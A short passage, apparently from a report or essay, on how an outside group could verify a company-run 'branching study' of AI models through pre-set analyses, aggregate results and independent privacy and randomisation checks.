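For a full branching study, an outside group could fix the questions and the analysis in advance. The company would then assign the models, run the replays on its own servers, and give the group only the totals. This would probably be slow and resource-intensive, as Anthropic found even the pilot to be. It would also require trust in the company's procedures. For the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released data, and they could not. A branching study would need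 a different outside check, to confirm that the company assigned models at random and that the replays matched the live product.
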